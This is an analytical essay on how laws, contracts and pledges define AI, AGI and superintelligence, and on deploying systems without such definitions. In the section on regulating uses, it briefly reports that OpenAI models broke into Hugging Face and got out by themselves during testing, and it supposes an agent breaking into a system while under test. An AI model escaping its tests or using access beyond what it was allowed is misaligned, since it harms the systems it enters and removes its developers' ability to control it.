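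Agreement among experts isn't a complete safeguard either. In June 2026 the Court refused to hear the appeal of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner. *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case* (Totenberg, 2026) reports that he would probably be executed even though experts for both sides had found him ineligible.

### What carries over to AI

The Griggs rule applies to AI almost unchanged, since a hospital can ask whether a model's benchmark score predicts how well it does the hospital's own work. Margins of error also apply. If a model correctly answers 71 of 100 questions drawn at random from a larger pool, its score on the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere from 62 to 80 percent, so a buyer has little reason to prefer a rival model that got 74.

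Both safeguards depend on somebody who can challenge the score. Duke Power's employees could sue, but people in Italy or Poland had no way to contest what Brigham said about them, and Carrie Buck's lawyer did not try to contest her score. Patients may never learn that their hospital bought a system partly because of its benchmark score, so they cannot object that the benchmark was the wrong one.

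Employers use short tests because they can't have every applicant do the job for a month. But a firm can run an AI model on thousands of past cases before relying on it, so it has less excuse for judging the model by an abstract score.

The speed at which developers replace AI models is a bigger problem. Psychologists took twenty-four years to correct the figure of 0.51, and the tests remained useful meanwhile because people and their jobs change fairly slowly. A developer may replace a model before anyone has finished a two-year study of its work, and a score that predicted the old model's performance may not predict the new one's.

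Employers can also tolerate a weak predictor because they hire many different people. A firm that chooses a hundred workers with a test that correlates at 0.31 will make plenty of mistakes, but its workforce will be somewhat better on average. If it chooses one model and runs a hundred copies, a mistake in that choice affects every copy.

The greatest difference is who suffers when a score is wrong. A wrong score would have hurt Hall himself, and the Court had good reason to give him the benefit of the doubt. When a test of an AI system is wrong, the harm falls mainly on other people. If the margin of error leaves open whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, the people who could be harmed should get the benefit of the doubt.

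## Writing a definition of AI into law

A judge who hears a case about AI has to decide whether the law covers the system in question, even in a borderline case that a scientist could leave open. Companies also need to know in advance whether a rule will apply to their products. Legislators therefore draw lines that scientists wouldn't call natural. For example, many countries set the age of adulthood at eighteen, although people mature gradually.

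An article in The Conversation argues that laws on AI "simply will not operate" without a definition, and suggests starting from Legg and Hutter's. Their definition would work poorly in a statute, because it gives every agent a score that nobody can compute exactly, and legislators would still have to choose the minimum score at which the law applies. Paul Waller, a visiting fellow at the University of Bradford, agrees that a law needs a clear scope but thinks "artificial intelligence" is the wrong term to define that scope. He would have legislators name the harmful things people do, whatever technology they use.

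### Human or technical wording, broad or narrow scope

*One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes two choices for legislators who want to define AI.

Lawmakers have to choose between defining AI by comparison with people and listing its technical features. The US Department of Defense compared machines with people when it defined AI as "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". New techniques don't make this wording obsolete, but the AI effect might, because people often stop thinking a task requires intelligence once machines can do it. A court might have to decide whether planning a route still "normally requires" intelligence now that phones do it routinely.

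Technical wording is more precise but goes out of date. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, agreed on a definition in 2019 that covered systems making predictions, recommendations or decisions. O'Shaughnessy points out that this definition arguably left out programs that generate text and pictures, which soon became the best-known kind of AI.

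Legislators also have to choose how broad the definition should be. A law that covers only complex modern systems is easier to follow and enforce, but simple programs can do the same kinds of harm. When British school exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, regulators used an algorithm to calculate grades from teachers' assessments and past data. Students and parents complained that it was opaque and unreliable, and senior civil servants eventually resigned. Because the algorithm used decades-old statistical methods, a law restricted to deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, would not have covered it. O'Shaughnessy recommends a broad scope by default, narrowed only where enforcement requires it or where a harm comes solely from complex systems.

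### Four texts and three systems

The US Congress chose breadth in section 238(g) of a 2018 defence act. Dalton, in *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, gives the text and a critique. Under it, AI includes anything that fits one of these five descriptions:

- a system that works in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", or that learns from experience and improves with data;
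- a system that solves tasks calling for humanlike abilities, such as perception, planning or physical action;
- a system designed to think or act like a human;
- a set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task", machine learning among them;
- a system designed to act rationally, such as a robot that pursues goals by perceiving, planning and acting.

Dalton explains that the definition gave a vast department a common vocabulary, supported the appointment of a senior official for AI and justified billions of dollars in spending. A broad definition does limited harm there, since a programme wrongly counted as AI gets some extra coordination rather than a fine. But it encourages "AI washing", in which people relabel ordinary software as AI to attract money. Other federal bodies later used the definition as a template, which Dalton thinks caused problems where they needed a precise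 rule for regulation.

The OECD revised its definition of AI in 2023. In the earlier version, a system worked towards objectives that people had defined. In the revised version, the objectives may be implicit, the outputs include "content", and the system must infer from its input how to produce them. Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act follows this wording closely, but adds that the system operates with some degree of autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", a system need not adapt to count as AI, so the definition distinguishes AI from other software mainly by whether it infers how to produce its outputs.

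These definitions are easier to compare on three systems:

- A benefits office has a spreadsheet formula that adds up a household's income and displays "refuse" if the total is above a limit.
- A bank has a statistical credit scorer that estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay a loan.
- A travel firm has an agent built on a language model, which reads customers' e-mails and then books and pays for their trips.

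| Definition | Spreadsheet formula | Credit scorer | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US section 238(g), 2018 | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
| OECD, 2019 | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
| OECD, 2023 | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| EU Article 3(1), read with the Commission's guidelines | No | Disputed | Yes |

All four definitions cover the agent, the system most likely to surprise its owner. The 2019 wording might not have covered a program that only wrote text, but it covers the agent because the agent makes decisions.

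Simple systems are difficult to classify. Adding up incomes is a cognitive task when a clerk does it, and Dalton warns that the American wording could cover rule-based software. The formula also meets a literal reading of the OECD's 2019 definition, because it pursues an objective that people set and produces a decision. It is hard to say that the formula *infers* anything, though, since an official wrote the whole rule. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) expressly exclude ordinary spreadsheets without AI features.

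### The bank's formula

The credit scorer is harder to place. Suppose it uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and considers only how many payments an applicant has missed:

chance of default = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −3 + missed payments

A bank's scorer gives an applicant with no missed payments a 5 per cent chance of default, and one with two missed payments a 27 per cent chance. If a computer found the starting score of −3 and the weight on each missed payment by fitting them to thousands of past loans, the system learned from data. If a bank manager chose the same numbers from experience, a person wrote the rule. According to the AI Act's preamble, the definition should not cover rules "defined solely by natural persons", so only the first scorer could be AI. Because both scorers would treat every applicant identically, an inspector would have to ask how the bank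 built its scorer.

It is unclear whether the fitted version of the bank's scorer counts as AI. The Commission lists learning from labelled examples among the techniques that make a system AI, and gives fraud detection as an example. But it also excludes systems used to improve or speed up established methods "such as linear or logistic regression" because, it says, they do not go beyond basic data processing. It treats long use as a sign of this. The exclusion may apply to every system based on logistic regression, or only to software that makes such calculations faster, in which case the scorer could still be covered.

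Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reads the Commission's guidelines as excluding systems based on logistic regression, and reports that the Commission made this exclusion on request. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that logistic regression falls within the Act's definition. Going by the text of the Act, ICCL has the stronger argument, because finding weights from past loans is clearly learning from data. Long use is also poor evidence that a method is harmless, as the British exam grades showed.

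*The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), written by lawyers for Data Protection Report, finds no obvious logic behind the guidelines' examples of what counts as AI. Under the guidelines, a spam filter trained on labelled e-mails is AI, and so is an early medical expert system, even though doctors supplied its knowledge. A chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by fixed rules, broadly as Deep Blue did, is not.

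The answer matters to the bank because the AI Act lists judging people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, which brings duties such as testing and human oversight. A bank that used a neural network would have those duties, but a rival that used logistic regression to refuse the same people might not. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The definition matters little for most other systems. The Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will not be subject to duties under the Act, because those duties apply mainly to particular uses. An overly broad definition therefore does fairly little harm, since nearly all the extra systems fall outside the listed uses. But if the definition excludes a credit scorer, nothing later in the Act covers that system, although other laws on lending and personal data still apply to it. This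 is a good reason to follow O'Shaughnessy's advice and start with a broad definition.

### New York's eighteen months

New York City struggled with a broad definition. In August 2017 James Vacca, a city council member, proposed that city agencies publish the source code of the algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a critical history of what followed, reports that a later draft instead called for the mayor to publish a list of the systems. By December negotiators had removed every disclosure requirement and left only a task force to make recommendations. The council passed this version 47 to 0.

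The law defined an automated decision system as a computerised implementation of an algorithm used "to make or assist in making decisions". The spreadsheet formula, the credit scorer and the travel agent would all fit this definition if a city agency used them. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) said in its final report that the definition arguably included internet searches. Some members wanted to keep it broad so that nothing important escaped review. Others thought it would make the important systems hard to pick out from the trivial ones and make any recommendation impossible to carry out. The task force considered alternatives "over many months" but never agreed on one.

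In April 2019, almost a year after the mayor appointed the task force, its chairs told the council that they still had no agreed definition. They also admitted that the members had not reviewed any of the city's systems. By the time the task force reported in November, it had looked at four, from the transport, police, education and fire departments.

O'Shaughnessy blames the definition, and writes that the task force ended by simply defining which systems should be subject to oversight. That is a little harsh, because the task force also recommended, in very general terms, a central office to manage the systems, public information about them, and a process for checking whether they harmed some groups more than others.

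Some members of New York City's task force blamed the city. Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute, told WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* that officials had stonewalled requests for basic information. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* reports that she rejected the suggestion that a broad definition had been an obstacle. She thought whether a spreadsheet fell under the definition should depend on what an agency used it for. A formula that decides who gets a benefit can greatly affect someone's life, unlike one that adds up the stationery budget.

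The timing supports her. Negotiators removed the list of systems from the bill before the task force existed, so resistance to disclosure came before any argument about scope. Outside groups had also sent the task force a definition in August 2018. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2019), whose founder had served on the task force, notes that these groups had agreed on one. They were like-minded, and none would have had to run the resulting programme, so their agreement shows only that a workable definition was available. But in April 2019 the city said it had no plan to produce a list, even of systems that plainly qualified. A week later AI Now published a list it had compiled from news reports and public documents.

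Looking at twenty real systems would have been a good way to find out where the definition's boundary should go, though some members defended the city by saying that such a broad definition made it hard to pick examples for review. The argument over scope took months, but a perfect definition in the first week would still have left the members without the information they needed. They also disagreed about whether the new office should have enforcement powers.

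The task force made progress once it gave up on the definition and asked which systems deserved attention first. It proposed criteria such as whether a system uses personal information, how easily somebody can explain it, and how large and lasting its effects are. An agency can apply these without deciding exactly what counts as an automated decision system. The mayor then created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer, and a council member introduced a bill requiring yearly reports on the systems in use, similar to a proposal the council had dropped two years earlier.

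### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. The treaty's latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026, and 163 states had called in October for negotiations on an instrument.

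Definitions were once a serious obstacle in talks on autonomous weapons, because a government that proposed a definition was in effect also proposing how much it would give up. In a position paper of April 2018, China described these weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in effect and able to evolve by themselves. Few generals would want a weapon that they couldn't stop, so armies would have given up almost nothing under a ban on such weapons. A wider definition, which includes any weapon that can choose and attack targets after someone activates it, covers some anti-missile systems that navies have used on ships for decades.

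By 2026 the main definitions of autonomous weapons had come much closer together. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes them as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention in those functions, and adds that not all of them use AI. The US Department of Defense uses almost the same definition, although the United States opposed the treaty campaigners wanted. Diplomats could also leave intelligence out of the discussion, because a mine that explodes at the sound of a ship's engine raises some of the same questions as a drone with a neural network.

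The government experts had agreed on the elements of a possible instrument before the conference began. The conference was divided mostly over whether the rules should be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, cites diplomats as saying that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had already led to the cancellation of some formal sessions. Negotiators then spent hours of the last night on a few words.

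The definition looks more like an excuse for the latest delay than its cause. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) lists definitions among the things on which countries still differ, along with military uses and how far negotiations should go. But if every government had accepted the American definition in November, those that opposed a binding treaty would still have had reasons to oppose it. The definition could become a cause of delay again before 2028. The experts agreed on their elements when nobody had decided whether the result would be binding, and governments will probably read the same words more strictly if violating them has consequences.

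### Two glossaries

American and Chinese specialists discuss military AI without first agreeing on definitions. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Each side writes its own glossary to show the other how it uses terms. Brookings (2024) published the first American glossary in August, and the group added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. The definitions are not official, although many come from government documents.

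This is close to Chalmers's method of giving each meaning its own subscript. The entry for "existential risk" shows why the method helps. Many writers, Müller and Cannon among them, use the term to mean a risk of human extinction. The American glossary also counts any event that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of the world's population, or make at least half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable. A Chinese official who assumed the term meant extinction could badly misread an American proposal about existential risk. After reading the entry, she can respond to the proposal without adopting its vocabulary.

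The glossary also breaks vague phrases into parts that people can discuss separately. "Meaningful human control" requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon and to know enough about the target and context to judge whether an attack is lawful. The weapon must also be properly tested and the operators properly trained. A negotiator who dislikes the phrase can still say which of these conditions her government would accept.

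Diplomats can hold talks using separate glossaries, but to make binding rules they eventually have to agree on common wording, at least for the weapons or acts they ban. Otherwise, each country could judge its own conduct by its own definition, and two countries could deploy the same weapon without either admitting to a breach.

### Regulating something other than AI

Legislators who would rather not define AI can attach duties to a use, a developer, an amount of computing or a kind of behaviour.

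Waller prefers to regulate uses of AI, with regulators asking how new methods change the harms that can occur in fields such as medical diagnosis, employment and policing. A lending rule of this kind would cover every credit-scoring system, so nobody would need to argue about whether logistic regression counts as AI. This approach works less well for general-purpose models, which have no single use and can do harm before anyone puts them to use. Waller writes that laboratory experiments need not generally concern regulators until they leave the lab. But the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got out by themselves while they were still being tested.

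A law can instead base its duties on who the developer is. California's frontier AI law of 2025 places its heaviest duties on developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Officials can check revenue in a company's accounts, and the rule spares small firms the paperwork. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded start-up with few customers could train an equally capable model and avoid those duties. A company that publishes its model for anyone to download also loses control over how others modify it.

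#### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Legislators like it because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. The main legal thresholds are these:

| Law or guidance | Operations used in training | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines on general-purpose models, 2025 | More than 10^23 | One sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can also generate language, images or video |
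| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | The law presumes "systemic risk", which brings duties on testing and security |
| California's law of 2025 | More than 10^26 | The model counts as a frontier model |

A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations needed to train a model by multiplying its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and well below California's for a frontier model. No known danger begins at either threshold, so the difference between them reflects how cautious each legislature chose to be.

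The main failure is that the same amount of computing produces a more capable model every year. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, a developer could match the model above eight months later with 6 × 10^24 operations, and the EU's presumption would not apply to the new model. After two years, 1.5 × 10^24 operations would be enough.

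Training compute also leaves out whatever happens after training. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC Prize's games with one harness than with the other, although its training was the same. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission change the threshold and designate a model below it as a systemic risk. Doing that well requires evidence of what the model can do, so compute works better as a reason to examine a model closely than as a measure of danger. Some developers set their own capability thresholds for this reason.

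#### Regulating verbs

The legal scholars Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley go further in *You Might Be a Robot* (2020). They doubt that a right definition of robots or AI exists, because the technology is so varied and changes so quickly. They think the definition in a California law on social media bots, for example, is broad enough to include some people who merely use a smartphone. Wherever possible, they want laws to regulate behaviour rather than things, or, as they put it, verbs rather than nouns.

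Part of American lending law already works like this. A lender that refuses someone credit must give the specific reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them, whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a neural network made the decision. A bank can't avoid this duty by arguing that its scoring system isn't AI, and a lender whose model is too complicated to explain must solve that problem before using it. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court similarly judged hiring tests by whether they were related to the job, regardless of what they were called.

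Some rules have to refer to AI. If a law requires companies to tell customers when they are talking to a machine, someone has to decide what counts, including whether the rule covers a person reading out replies that a model wrote. For such rules, Casey and Lemley suggest that courts decide case by case, using functional criteria. If a written definition is necessary, they want regulators to write it and treat it as temporary. This approach keeps the law up to date, but a company may not learn that a rule applies to it until someone sues.

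The most serious problem with regulating behaviour is that it mostly works after harm has been done. A lender that breaks the law can compensate an applicant, but no court could repair the damage if a model helped somebody release a pathogen. Laws about behaviour also usually assume that a person acted. Many computer crime laws apply only to someone who *intentionally* enters a system without permission, and if an agent breaks in while its developer is testing it, there may be no such person. A legislature could make developers responsible for what their agents do regardless of intent, but it would then need to define which programs count as agents.

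## Tying a contract or a pledge to the arrival of AGI

For nearly seven years, OpenAI's deal with Microsoft included a condition tied to the arrival of AGI. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology, so which company got billions of dollars could have depended on how AGI was defined. The companies appear to have dropped the condition in April 2026, before OpenAI had invoked it.

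### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but it did not say how to test for AGI or who would decide. In July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) follows the clause through OpenAI's announcements and points out that such an agreement needs something more concrete than the charter's definition.

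OpenAI later said on its website that its board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licence would not cover AGI. The board's duty was to humanity rather than to investors, but a ruling that OpenAI had attained AGI would still have favoured the board's own company. Outsiders also had little idea what evidence the board would accept. OpenAI introduced a scale for tracking its progress in 2024, and Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI fell on it.

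The best-known version of the test rests on a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site, which described a 2023 agreement between the companies and cited documents that OpenAI had given investors. As Willison quotes the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. As The Decoder reads the report, the agreement kept the charter's definition and added this condition to it. The companies did not mention the figure when they announced new terms in 2025 and 2026.

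An *ability* to generate profits doesn't appear in any accounts, so a judge would have to forecast prices, costs and competition for years ahead. If the agreement required actual profits, accountants could check them, but Microsoft would then have lost its rights only after OpenAI had earned enough to pay its early investors in full, and "AGI" would have meant little more than reaching that point. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, and that a source told The Information that Microsoft would get anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If the source was right, the clause was much less of a threat to Microsoft than its reputation suggests.

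OpenAI (2025) announced a new procedure on 28 October of that year. An independent expert panel would "now" verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, which implies that OpenAI had previously been able to declare it alone. Several things would end once the panel agreed:

- OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft.
- Microsoft would lose its right to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would end in 2030 in any case.
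- Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and to selling access to its models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. A declaration of AGI would apparently also benefit it, because until then the agreement limited how much computing it could use to develop AGI from OpenAI's technology. Microsoft also held about 27 per cent of OpenAI, so as a shareholder it would have recovered part of what it lost as a business partner.

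The companies had the most to fight over in the revenue share, which *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts at 20 per cent. If OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year, each year's delay in the panel's verdict would be worth $10 billion to Microsoft. OpenAI had set 2030 as the latest end date for the research rights, but it announced no such date for the revenue share. It also did not announce who would appoint the panel, what evidence the experts would consider, or what would happen if they split.

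Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement of 27 February 2026, quoted by Willison, that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed. They did not publish the definition. Their more pressing disagreement that month was over cloud computing. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and distribute its platform for AI agents. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action.

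On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Microsoft published a matching announcement. OpenAI didn't mention AGI, so we can only infer that the AGI clause was removed, but Willison and Foley both infer this, and the wording is hard to read any other way.

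| Terms | Who decides | Evidence | What OpenAI gains from a yes | If the companies disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original licence, from 2019 | OpenAI's board, by its own later account | The charter's definition | Microsoft's licence excludes AGI | No published procedure |
| 2023 agreement, by press report | Presumably still the board | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | The same, though perhaps not before 2030 | Not reported |
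| October 2025 | OpenAI declares and a panel verifies | Unpublished | An end to revenue sharing, exclusivity and shared research | The panel rules, by unpublished rules |
| April 2026 | Nobody needs to | The calendar and a cap on payments | Nothing | They have no reason to argue about AGI |

Under the terms announced in April 2026, the definition of AGI does not affect what OpenAI or Microsoft receives. When OpenAI's president said in September that he believed the company had reached AGI, Microsoft's licence and payments did not depend on whether he was right.

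### The charter's pledge to stop competing

OpenAI also promised the public in its charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

The charter defines AGI, but not "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", and it doesn't say who should estimate the chance of success. Suppose a rival's engineers put it at 60 per cent and OpenAI's managers put it at 40. The rival's later success wouldn't prove the managers wrong, since events with a 40 per cent chance happen quite often. The rival would gain if the pledge took effect, and so would the public if that prevented a dangerous race. OpenAI, which presumably decides whether the pledge applies,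 would give up much of its business. A rival that disagreed with the decision could complain, but the charter gives it no way to appeal.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the pledge is about "assisting other organizations to advance safety" instead of racing them late in AGI development. That may be a smaller commitment, since a company could share its safety research with a rival and still sell competing products.

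The pledge also applies only if the other project gets close to AGI before OpenAI does. If OpenAI already has AGI, nobody else can get there first, so the pledge no longer applies. OpenAI could therefore escape it by adopting a loose definition of AGI and announcing that it has built one.

### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a one-sentence call for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers would build it safely and controllably. More than 71,000 people have signed the call.

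The sentence that signatories of Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* endorsed doesn't define superintelligence, but an introductory paragraph describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The organiser's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition (Hardin, 2026)*, uses "most" instead of "essentially all". A system that outperformed everyone on sixty tasks out of a hundred would meet the second description but not the first. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described superintelligence as AI "vastly more capable than humans", without specifying how many tasks.

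Signatories also seem to disagree about what they are asking for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposal is not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures. On his reading, a technical advance could end the prohibition. The actor Stephen Fry says that superintelligence would by definition be "a power that we could neither understand nor control". If Fry is right, scientists could never agree that developers will build it controllably, so the ban would be permanent.

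Nobody has the job of deciding when the conditions for lifting the ban are met. In the Institute's own poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. If 64 per cent later said they wanted it built, supporters and opponents could still disagree about whether that was strong public support. The companies building the most capable models would gain from lifting the ban, so they would have a strong reason to argue that the conditions had been met.

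A ban on *developing* something is also difficult because the builders may learn whether a system qualifies only after they have built it. MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues tried to get round this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, whose draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. A council initially made up of the United States and China would govern the agreement.

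An inspector could apply these limits without a definition of superintelligence, but they are much stricter than the sentence people signed. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would prohibit new training on that scale, although nobody thinks DeepSeek-R1 is superintelligent. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous. The treaty would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence, and inspectors would have to interpret that word to enforce the restriction.

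### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* reports that the term "super intelligence" appears only in the accord's title. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* says the commitments concern "frontier models". Each company promises to monitor what its models can do, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for oversight.

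Trump defined "Super Intelligence" the same day, in a separate executive order telling federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order, which gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. That meaning is close to the OECD's 2019 definition, so it arguably includes the benefits office's spreadsheet formula. Under this definition, the Future of Life Institute's ban would appear to cover most of the AI already in use.

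The missing definition does little harm to the accord itself, because none of the commitments depends on superintelligence arriving. A company could evade them more easily by denying that a model is "frontier". Press accounts of the accord report no definition of that term either, and no procedure for resolving disagreements between an auditor and a company. The accord is voluntary, so for now the company would presumably make the final decision.

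That could change. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The order also gave Trump's science adviser until late November 2026 to propose a statutory definition of super intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that only Congress can change the existing definition, and that broadening or narrowing it could change which products fall under laws that rely on it.

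### Why people sign vague triggers

OpenAI and Microsoft had good reasons to leave AGI vague in 2019. Nobody knew what it would look like, and a precise test might have aged badly. If they had chosen Turing's game, GPT-4.5 could have ended Microsoft's rights by passing it in 2025. The vagueness also let Microsoft treat AGI as remote and let OpenAI promise that no investor would own it. Negotiating an exact definition might have exposed a disagreement that stopped the deal, and Microsoft went on to invest $13 billion in OpenAI.

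The cost of agreeing on a precise definition also matters. Suppose agreeing on an exact test would have cost $20 million in 2019, and the companies saw a 5 per cent chance of a dispute costing $200 million. The expected cost of a dispute was then $10 million, so leaving the term vague was cheaper. If the chance of a dispute later rises to 50 per cent and its cost to $2 billion, the expected cost becomes $1 billion, far more than the exact test would have cost.

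Leaving the term vague, however, postpones the argument until the two sides are least able to compromise, because by then both can see who would gain from each wording. A company about to announce AGI will want an easy test, while a partner about to lose its rights will want a hard one.

OpenAI and Microsoft managed to replace their AGI trigger, first with a panel and then with dates. Each had other things to trade, since OpenAI wanted to sell through other clouds and Microsoft could get payments that no longer depended on AGI. This supports using a vague trigger between companies that expect to keep doing business, particularly if they add a date on which the rights end whether or not AGI has arrived.

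The option to renegotiate is a much weaker defence of the charter's pledge than of a contract, because nobody can renegotiate with OpenAI on the public's behalf, and OpenAI can decide that no rival is close enough. The Statement on Superintelligence can be vague because its organisers wanted to show how many people oppose a rush. But a legislature that adopted the ban it calls for would have to settle what the signatories left open.

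### The charter's pledge with a judge and a date

OpenAI could rewrite its pledge so that somebody else could tell whether it applied. One version, with invented numbers, would be:

> If METR reports, on or before 31 December 2030, that another developer's AI system has completed at least 80 of METR's 100 test projects and that OpenAI's best system has completed fewer than 80, OpenAI will start no training run above 10^25 operations for one year after the report and will lend the other developer fifty researchers for that year. Each project is unpublished software work that took a team of professional engineers at least a month. A system completes a project if, without human help, its program passes every check that METR wrote beforehand. The pledge applies only if the other developer let METR test its system for dangerous abilities before release. METR's report is final. The pledge ends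 on 31 December 2030.

This version would pass, or nearly pass, Howard's clarity test. OpenAI would still lose if the answer were yes, but it would no longer decide the answer, and it could not release itself by announcing that it had reached AGI.

The rewrite has drawbacks. Software is only part of economically valuable work, so a developer could reach 80 projects and still be far from AGI as the charter defines it. Letting METR test a system is also a weak substitute for being "safety-conscious". METR would have to agree to do this and build the projects, and OpenAI could wait for the pledge to expire. But OpenAI would then have to renew the pledge or let it lapse in public, whereas under the present wording it can do nothing and say that no rival has come close.

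## Deciding whether to deploy a system without deciding whether it is intelligent

A pledge about AGI needs a judge and a date because the company that made it and the people relying on it may want different answers. A hospital buying software has an easier job, since it can write its own test and run it before anyone depends on the result. It does not have to decide whether the software is intelligent, but it does have to do seven things, most of them before it sees any results:

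1. Name the use, including who will act on what the system produces.
2. List what the system must do and what it must not do.
3. Choose measures for everything on the list.
4. Set the pass mark before testing.
5. Limit the system's access to what the use requires.
6. Monitor the system once people are using it.
7. Fix in advance which findings would reverse the decision.

The fourth step is tempting to skip because a manager who has seen a score of 91 will find it easy to believe that 90 was always good enough.

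### A triage tool in an emergency department

Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need a doctor. Suppose an emergency department sees 50,000 patients a year, of whom 2,500 need a doctor within minutes. A nurse at the desk picks them out. A company offers a program that reads the nurse's notes, the patient's pulse and blood pressure, and the medical record, then marks the patient as urgent or not. The figures in this example are invented.

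The hospital wants the program to catch emergencies the nurses miss. The program must not move anyone down the queue or report a check it didn't make.

The percentage of patients sorted correctly is a bad measure, because a program that never marked anybody as urgent would sort 95 per cent of patients correctly and miss every emergency. The hospital should count missed emergencies and false alarms separately and put a cost on each. It settles on $10,000 for a missed emergency, including the harm to the patient, and $200 for a false alarm, mostly for doctors' time and longer waits for everyone else. The program costs $400,000 a year.

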